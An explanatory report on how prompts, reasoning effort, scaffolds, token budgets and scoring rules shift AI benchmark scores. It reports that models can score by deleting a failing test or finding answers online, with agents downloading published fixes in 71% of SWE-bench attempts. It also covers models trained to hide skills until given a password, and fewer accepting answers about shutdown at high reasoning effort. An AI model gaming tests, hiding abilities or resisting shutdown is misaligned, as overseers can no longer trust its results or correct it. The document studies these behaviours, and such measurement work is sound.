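# How Evaluation Settings Change Measured AI Ability: Elicitation, Test-Time Compute and Fair Comparison

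## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system can do. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or operate a computer. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. It depends on the model, but also on how the testers worded the tasks, what software they put around the model, how much text they let it read and write, how many tries they allowed and how they marked the results. Changing one of these settings can move a single model's score by ten percentage points or more.

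### One task, from prompt to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for AI assistants, most of them simple for a person but tedious. One of the easy ones is how many people actually enrolled, according to the US National Institutes of Health website, in a clinical trial on the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. The correct answer is 90.

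The tester first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. A GAIA prompt gives formatting rules (end with the words "FINAL ANSWER", write numbers without commas or units) and then the question. Software splits the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and the model replies by producing more tokens one at a time. Many recent models begin with reasoning, in which they plan and check their work before answering. Providers often offer a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much reasoning the model does. The prompt, reasoning and answer must all fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

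A bare model can answer the trial question only from memory. It needs tools to look the number up, such as a web search or a way to run code, and the tools need a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that runs the searches the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. A model working in such a loop is an agent. The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit, and one complete attempt with all its steps is a trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

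One common limit is a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. Whether it includes input tokens matters a great deal, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every call. Suppose each of ten searches adds 5,000 tokens of results. The conversation ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the model has read 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 50,000 = 275,000 tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts all input, output and reasoning tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run ten hours and 5 million tokens but weights the tokens, so that an output token counts as two fresh input tokens and an input token the provider has cached counts as a tenth of one. If every reread token in the example came from the cache, the 275,000 tokens would count as 72,500. Two testers who report the same million-token budget may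 therefore be allowing very different amounts of work.

Suppose the agent finds the page and writes "FINAL ANSWER: 90". A short program compares this with the stored answer, ignoring trivial differences of format, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. "Ninety participants" would break the format rules and risk a zero, even though the agent had found the right page. The program checks only the final answer, not the trajectory, so a lucky guess earns the same 1 as careful research. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros. Other benchmarks need other grading methods, such as software tests for code, a second language model that applies a list of criteria to medical advice, or a check of the environment's final state. Anthropic notes that when an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

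### "Cannot" and "never had the means"

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the full set of rules for the test, which evaluators call the protocol. The protocol includes the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, and how testers query the model and score its output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

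In GAIA's first results, GPT-4's score depended on how the model was run. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 15% with add-on tools, while people scored 92%. When Mialon and colleagues ran it inside AutoGPT, an early scaffold that picked its tools automatically, it did worse than GPT-4 with no tools, even on easy questions. They suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and generation settings were the cause.

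Models have long since surpassed those scores, but results still depend on the evaluation protocol. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 56.4% of 165 GAIA questions in one scaffold and 64.2% in the same scaffold at high reasoning effort. Some of that difference of thirteen questions could be due to chance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds under more controlled conditions. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, it found gaps of up to 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points when those runs were counted as failures.

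A model may score zero on a task because it is unable to do it or because it wasn't given the means. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

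In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, proposed sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR advises fixing these and rerunning the task, or even counting the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and they still count as failures if work on separate practice tasks has not fixed them. Other failures fall between these two kinds because fixing them involves a trade-off. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes, but pushing it to hurry would lower its score on other tasks. METR called its own guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned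 guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Sorting failures takes judgement, so two honest testers could disagree about a given run.

Models sometimes fail a task because the task itself is flawed. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the hidden tests checked for it in one particular place. Anthropic adds in its guide that when one of today's best models fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

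### Elicitation, and why a score is usually a lower bound

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, software, computation or further training to get a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI estimates that the gain can be equivalent to using five to twenty times as much computation in training.

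Elicitation was at first a matter of wording the prompt. Around 2020, researchers working with OpenAI's GPT-3 found that including a few worked examples ("few-shot" prompting) brought out abilities that the question alone did not. Chain-of-thought prompting followed about two years later. Asking the model to write out its steps, most famously with the phrase "let's think step by step", raised scores on problems that need several steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) then introduced o1, a model that had learned by trial and reward to produce long chains of thought without a special prompt. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1 as applying the step-by-step idea both in training and at test time. On the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the time it spent thinking. Test-time compute,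 the computation used while a model works on a task, thus became a setting with a large effect of its own. A plot of score against test-time compute is called a scaling curve, and the stretch where more compute adds almost nothing to the score is called a plateau.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the score that better elicitation would reach. Write S(M, P) for the average score of model M under protocol P, and let C(M) be the highest value of S(M, P) over all the protocols that a capable user could really set up. The gap is C(M) − S(M, P). It cannot be negative if P is one of those protocols, because C(M) is the maximum over all of them. A score is called a lower bound because someone else may find a better protocol than the one the tester tried. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which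 a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others, and treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

Researchers can check the argument where they know the true ability in advance, as *The Elicitation Game* did with models deliberately trained to hide a skill until they receive a password. Prompting alone recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training recovered it in the most resistant kind of model. The size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary models, because nobody deliberately hid skills in them, but a failed prompt is still weak evidence that they lack an ability.

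The gap between the bound and the ceiling varies. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. More tokens would evidently not have helped there, though another scaffold might. According to a 2026 METR note on capability metrics, a single score at a fixed budget is sufficient for most purposes when scores level off early as the budget grows, but more is needed when they keep rising.

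The bound no longer holds when one of its assumptions is false. A model can score points without having the ability if it found the benchmark's answers online, deleted the test that its code was failing, or saw the solution in its training data. The protocol may also include help that no real user has. Mialon and colleagues chose GPT-4's tools by hand for each question, so they called the result an "oracle" estimate. A more common case is oracle feedback, where the tester tells the model during the test whether its submitted answer is correct.

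Chance can also push a score above the ceiling. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on 100 questions, and with each prompt the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The ten scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best will average about 58%. Reporting the best score would then overstate the model's ability by about 8 points. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, addresses both errors, since testing only one model underestimates the best available performance and taking the maximum over noisy runs overestimates it. The usual protection against overestimation is to tune on one set of questions and report the score on another.

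### Three questions that need different protocols

OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on the same AIME exams: 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% with 1,000 answers ranked by a separately trained scoring function. All three are correct, and which one to quote depends on what the reader wants to know.

Someone assessing danger, or the limits of the technology, wants to know what the model can do at its best. Measuring this requires generous budgets, prompts revised over several rounds, and work to get past refusals. Of the three scores, the 93% is the closest to the model's best, but it may still be too low.

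A company choosing an assistant for its staff wants to know what a typical user will get. The protocol should therefore copy ordinary use, including the default settings and a single answer, which makes the 74% the better estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that test set-ups often differ from those of deployed products. Reliability also matters more for this purpose. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, although its chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@k, with k = 3) is above 98%.

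Which of two models appears better can depend on the evaluation protocol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and its early version, o1-preview, scored 73.3% when each gave one answer per question. With a vote among 64 answers, o1 scored 78.0% and o1-preview 78.3%, so o1 no longer led. The International Network requires identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts and settings to differ between models, because a poorly suited prompt gives little evidence of what a model could do.

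### Which way each setting pushes

The table uses best-case ability as its standard. It is based on guidance from the International Network, METR and Anthropic, and on experiments by McFadyen and colleagues.

| Setting | Usual error | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer format | Understates | Unclear instructions, or a right answer in a form the scorer rejects. Overstates if testers tune the wording on the final test questions |
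| Reasoning effort | Understates | A low setting, or reasoning switched off |
| Tools and scaffold | Understates | Missing or faulty tools, poor handling of long conversations. Overstates if testers pick the tools question by question |
| Token budget and time limit | Understates | The run stops before the work is done |
| Number of attempts | Either | One try hides what a second would reach; credit for any success among many rewards luck |
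| Feedback during the test | Overstates | The tester reveals whether an answer is correct |
| Scoring rule | Either | Strict matching rejects valid answers; loopholes and lucky guesses earn credit |
| Safeguards | Understates | Refusals count as failures |
| Hosting of the model | Understates | The provider serves a compressed copy or a shorter context window |
| Exposure to the answers | Overstates | The model memorised the solutions or can find them online |

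A score also depends on which of a model's submissions count. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. They then rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then revised it into a worse one.

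Readers can seldom correct for such settings, because papers leave them out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

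## Prompts, answer formats and reasoning effort

A single call to a model has only a few settings: the prompt, the required answer format, the maximum output length and, for a reasoning model, how much it reasons before answering. Testers have to choose these before they add tools or long tasks.

### Wording, worked examples and stray punctuation

Evaluators usually put benchmark questions in a template, which may add an instruction, a few worked examples and a request to reason step by step. Trivial changes to the template made an enormous difference to older models' scores.

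In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), an early and often-cited study, Sclar and colleagues kept the meaning of each prompt fixed and changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), those changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues, with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

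Worked examples also require formatting choices, such as which character separates them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Su and colleagues could make any of the open models they compared rank first by choosing the separator.

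These best-to-worst gaps are larger than a tester would normally see. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the 33% is an outlier. Still, its average was 9 points below its score with the best separator, which is a larger gap than many published differences between models. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples is an easy partial fix, and it raised the score of one of the small models by 14 points.

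Reasoning models' scores seem to vary much less with the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. The first just asked for the answer, the second told the model it was an expert instructor and laid out a step-by-step method, and the third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

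The single-letter prompt would handicap an ordinary model, which does its working in the text of its answer. A reasoning model does its working before the answer begins, so the instruction does little harm, and asking it to think step by step adds little for the same reason.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to matter, which weakens the result, but QwQ-32B was just as stable at about 93%. The two smallest models, which scored around 60%, also showed no significant differences, but their results were too noisy to rule out small effects. One of them had seemed very sensitive on a single 77-question exam, scoring from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt. On the full 1,037 questions, its three scores were within 1.5 points of each other. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error on 77 questions is 5.6 points, so some reported prompt sensitivity is probably just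 chance variation in small samples.

*ReasonIF* (2025) also found no significant difference between two wordings in a test of how well three reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning. These results don't prove that the problem has gone away. Ku's prompts were all clear and well formed, which is an easier test than 30 odd separators.

### Correct answers that the scorer rejects

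Part of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many older benchmarks use software that searches the response for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: B". Others don't read a response and instead count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Like GAIA's format rules, either method can mark a model wrong on a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

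*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that do not reason before answering, using six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers both by the traditional rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the traditional rules, depending on the template. With the language-model judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

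Rankings also became more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Stable rankings do not always require a language model as the scorer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional scorer already simplified algebraic expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

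Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring, but their own human check suggests a more limited claim. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. The models always picked their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Average scores can stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, but a steady average does not mean the answer to a particular question is reliable. Su and colleagues also found a cause inside the model: good separators directed more of its attention to the relevant parts of the examples.

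### Answers cut off before they finish

Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may write in one response, and its reasoning usually counts towards the cap. If the cap arrives in the middle of the reasoning, there is no answer to mark and the question scores zero. The measured score is then

score = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish).

A model that finishes 80% of its responses and gets 90% of those right scores 72%. Raising the cap on response length will raise the score, but probably not to 90%, because models tend to write most on the questions they find hardest. Readers can see the problem if testers publish the share of unfinished responses. The total budget for a long task is separate from the cap on a single response, and it causes similar problems on a larger scale.

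### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Truncation was central to a public argument in 2025. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size.

They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Each model had to write out the complete list of moves without tools, within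 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On easy puzzles, thinking gave no advantage and sometimes hurt. It helped on moderate ones, but on harder ones both versions failed completely, starting at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Close to the point of failure, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt spelled out the solution algorithm. The paper suggests that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

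Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, discussed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that the AI pioneer Herb Simon had solved the same puzzle with a program in 1957, but conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

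- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's test included such cases and counted them as failures.
- At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, more than the cap allowed. Some models also wrote that they would stop early to keep the answer short.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved 15 disks with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had too few trials for firm statistics.

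The objection about River Crossing is correct, and the revised Apple paper drops those cases. It adds that performance mostly collapsed anyway at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

The token limit explains much less. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the cap, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen argues that models choose to stop early. But in the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that was only abbreviating its answer should produce legal moves until it stops. The limit did matter for the largest puzzles, and the revision removes all those with more than 12 disks.

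The short-program test shows that the models knew the method. They may have memorized it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. This fits Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. In both experiments, the hard part was carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the output limit could not explain a failure. The model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

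A constant error rate per move can look like a sudden loss of ability as disks are added. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the n-disk puzzle, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

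Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real data badly, because the errors are not independent. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant earlier tokens, add up over a repetitive task until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Accuracy a depends on the length of the task c and on two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions an error can take. For q = 2 their formula reduces to

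a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 30, 63% at 100 and 11% at 300. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning itself collapses.

Newer models still hit complexity thresholds. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and saw abrupt drops in performance, often of more than 50 points. They took these drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. That inference looks wrong, because the same power formula, which they use for the Tower of Hanoi, predicts a sharp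 fall from a small constant error rate alone.

The threshold also varies widely between models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which used a chain of simple look-up-and-combine steps, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in one response, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Dividing up the work can raise the threshold much further. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi into small pieces and made more than a million moves without a mistake. Apple's experiment did measure how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure by hand in one go, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can work out the procedure.

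### Choosing how hard the model thinks

Providers expose reasoning effort in different ways. OpenAI offers named levels such as low, medium and high, while for some other models the tester can set a maximum number of thinking tokens. A model may not do the amount of reasoning requested. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested reasoning budget and the length of the resulting reasoning. "High" may also mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies, so a report should give the number of tokens actually used alongside the label.

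Switching thinking off gives a rough idea of how much it affects scores. In Ku's experiment, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning questions. With an 8-point drop, a model that normally misses about two questions in a hundred would miss about ten.

How much thinking helps depends on the problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Shojaee and colleagues found that models with thinking off could match the thinking versions if they spent the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts and only one had to be correct. The thinking versions did better on the 2024 AIME exam, and by a wider margin on the 2025 exam. Thinking might help more on harder problems. But people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so difficulty may not explain the wider margin, and Shojaee and colleagues also raise the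 possibility that the models had seen more of the older questions in training.

### When more thinking lowers the score

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where the highest effort setting is not the best elicitation. In the simplest one, the model is asked how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes some irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

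Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning. When Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on questions with distracting probabilities and about 80% on those with distracting code. In its written reasoning, the model identifies the simple answer and then returns to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 held steady on the questions with probabilities and improved on those with code. Its weakness was trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One describes "a room of n people" and the chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, apparently because it no longer applied a memorised solution.

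In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this, so the harm from longer reasoning can depend on whether the prompt includes examples.

Gema and colleagues used two methods. They requested different amounts of reasoning, and they also let the model answer each question five times without a budget and compared its shorter responses with its longer ones. Some of the biggest drops in accuracy come from the second method. DeepSeek R1, for example, fell from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractions. But a model that gets confused on a particular attempt will probably also write more, so the confusion may cause the length. Drops under a requested budget are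 better evidence that the extra thinking itself does harm. Results under requested budgets were less consistent on logic-grid puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered.

The effect also did not appear on several standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose the problem, so their results show that it exists but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

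More reasoning can change a model's answers even to questions with no correct answer, and a safety test run at a single effort level would miss the change. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%.

All nine models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. Utsho and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve correctness on their puzzles, a weaker finding than a decline. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested models from as late as 2026, limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, reportedly peaks at that length. A tester who wants a model's best score therefore has to try several effort levels on practice questions,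 including some below the maximum.

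## Scaffolds, tools and time limits

Besides running the tools that a model requests, the scaffold controls what the model sees next and when the run ends.

### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical scaffold, the one used by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The first prompt combines the user's task with general instructions, a list of tools and some details about the computer. The model then requests tools, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, and reads each result before making its next request. The loop stops when the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

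Researchers call this pattern of alternately acting and observing ReAct. METR runs most of its tests in either a plain ReAct scaffold or a more elaborate one named Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. This takes many model calls per action, but it gives the model a chance to reject a bad idea before acting on it.

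Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are closer to ReAct than to Triframe. Codex adds a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, which are separate copies of the model that search the code or plan the next steps and then report back. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, with advice such as keeping a to-do list. Each company tuned its product for its own models.

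Mini-SWE-agent, at the other extreme, gives the model only a command line. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that its instructions and tool definitions take up 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. The model receives this text again at every step. Newer models may need less of it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's general instructions for its latest models with no measurable loss on coding tests.

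An extra tool can also make a test too easy. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and the solutions are on the public web. When Liu and Han let agents go online in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han threw those runs away and blocked the network.

### Compaction

The conversation gets longer with every step and eventually fills the context window. A simple scaffold then has to stop. Many others use compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and the scaffold starts a fresh conversation from the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently.

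Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give a precise rule for when to do this. If C is the context budget, h the length of the conversation so far and T a reserve, compaction starts when

C − h < T.

With a budget of 64,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,240, the scaffold compacts the conversation at about 54,000 tokens. The new conversation contains the general instructions, a summary and normally the last two steps word for word. The scaffold allows three compactions per run, so an agent can work through up to four windows' worth of text.

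When an agent's context is replaced with a summary, the agent loses anything the summary leaves out, such as a file name or error message it needs later. To measure how much this affects results, Li and colleagues had the same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, work on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, a difference of 13 tasks, some of which could be chance. Summaries can also mislead the agent. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) request decisions and next steps, and afterwards the agent cannot tell its own earlier plan from an established fact.

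Managing the context matters most when the window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model with a 20,480-token window and eight minutes per task. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when the scaffold kept the full conversation, and 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool results and stepped in if the model repeated itself or stalled.

With larger windows, running out of space may just be a sign that the model is struggling. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, and 11 attempts overflowed the window. In Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding scaffold, at most one attempt per run overflowed, but the model still failed most of the tasks that had overflowed in mini-SWE-agent.

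### Three studies that seem to disagree

Starace tested five models on two sets of GAIA questions, with three attempts per question. The study compared three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a complete plan and then carries it out, and one in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third rates the progress. On the harder set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-copy scaffold, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5 was far less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with gaps of 4 and 6 points on the two sets.

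Three features of the experiment weaken the 28-point result:

- ReAct had different tools. It came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. In Starace's regression, those two scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of success over ReAct by about 3.3 and 3.6. Two quite different designs with the same tools thus gave almost the same benefit, which suggests that the tools were responsible for much of it.
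- Reasoning was off for every model, to save money. A scaffold with a planning step may simply replace the planning that the model would otherwise do in its reasoning.
- Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. On the harder set, about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds failed, mostly because of a software fault in handling errors from web pages. Questions that send an agent to many web pages are probably harder than average, so leaving those runs out, as the 28-point figure does, may flatter the planning scaffolds. Counting them as failures, which gives the 14-point gap, is probably too harsh.

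Differences in tools don't explain one large effect. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 22.6% of the easier questions right with the plan-first scaffold, clearly less than with the plan-act-rate scaffold, which had the same tools.

METR reached a different result in February 2026, when it compared its own scaffolds with the commercial ones on long software tasks. It estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and for GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then used a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on many random redraws of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests it may have been worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

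Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon in Claude Code hardly changed when METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per attempt, even though the score had not clearly levelled off by 8 million. This suggests that the smaller budget did not limit Claude Code's performance much.

The products may also have been at a disadvantage because they are mostly designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do something more, such as commit the changes "if you want", although no user was there to reply. The adaptations of both products were still rough, and METR thinks better prompting could bring moderate gains. Codex looked even worse in an earlier comparison, where METR estimated a time horizon of under an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

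*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, also found that the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than success rates. It tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each model's success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other across the three scaffolds. But Qwen 3.6 Plus used 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

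That ratio is probably too high. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose, so 28,000 tokens per solved task comes to about 13,500 per attempt. An attempt took 18 turns on average, which leaves 750 tokens per turn. The instructions of the minimal mini-SWE-agent alone are longer than that, and the model also has to reread the conversation. Goose reports only a single total, which probably omits much of the repeated input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes.

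### What could reconcile them

None of these studies reported how much scores vary between runs of the same scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. Differences of a few points between scaffolds may therefore be due to chance.

Liu and Han compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best on average. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

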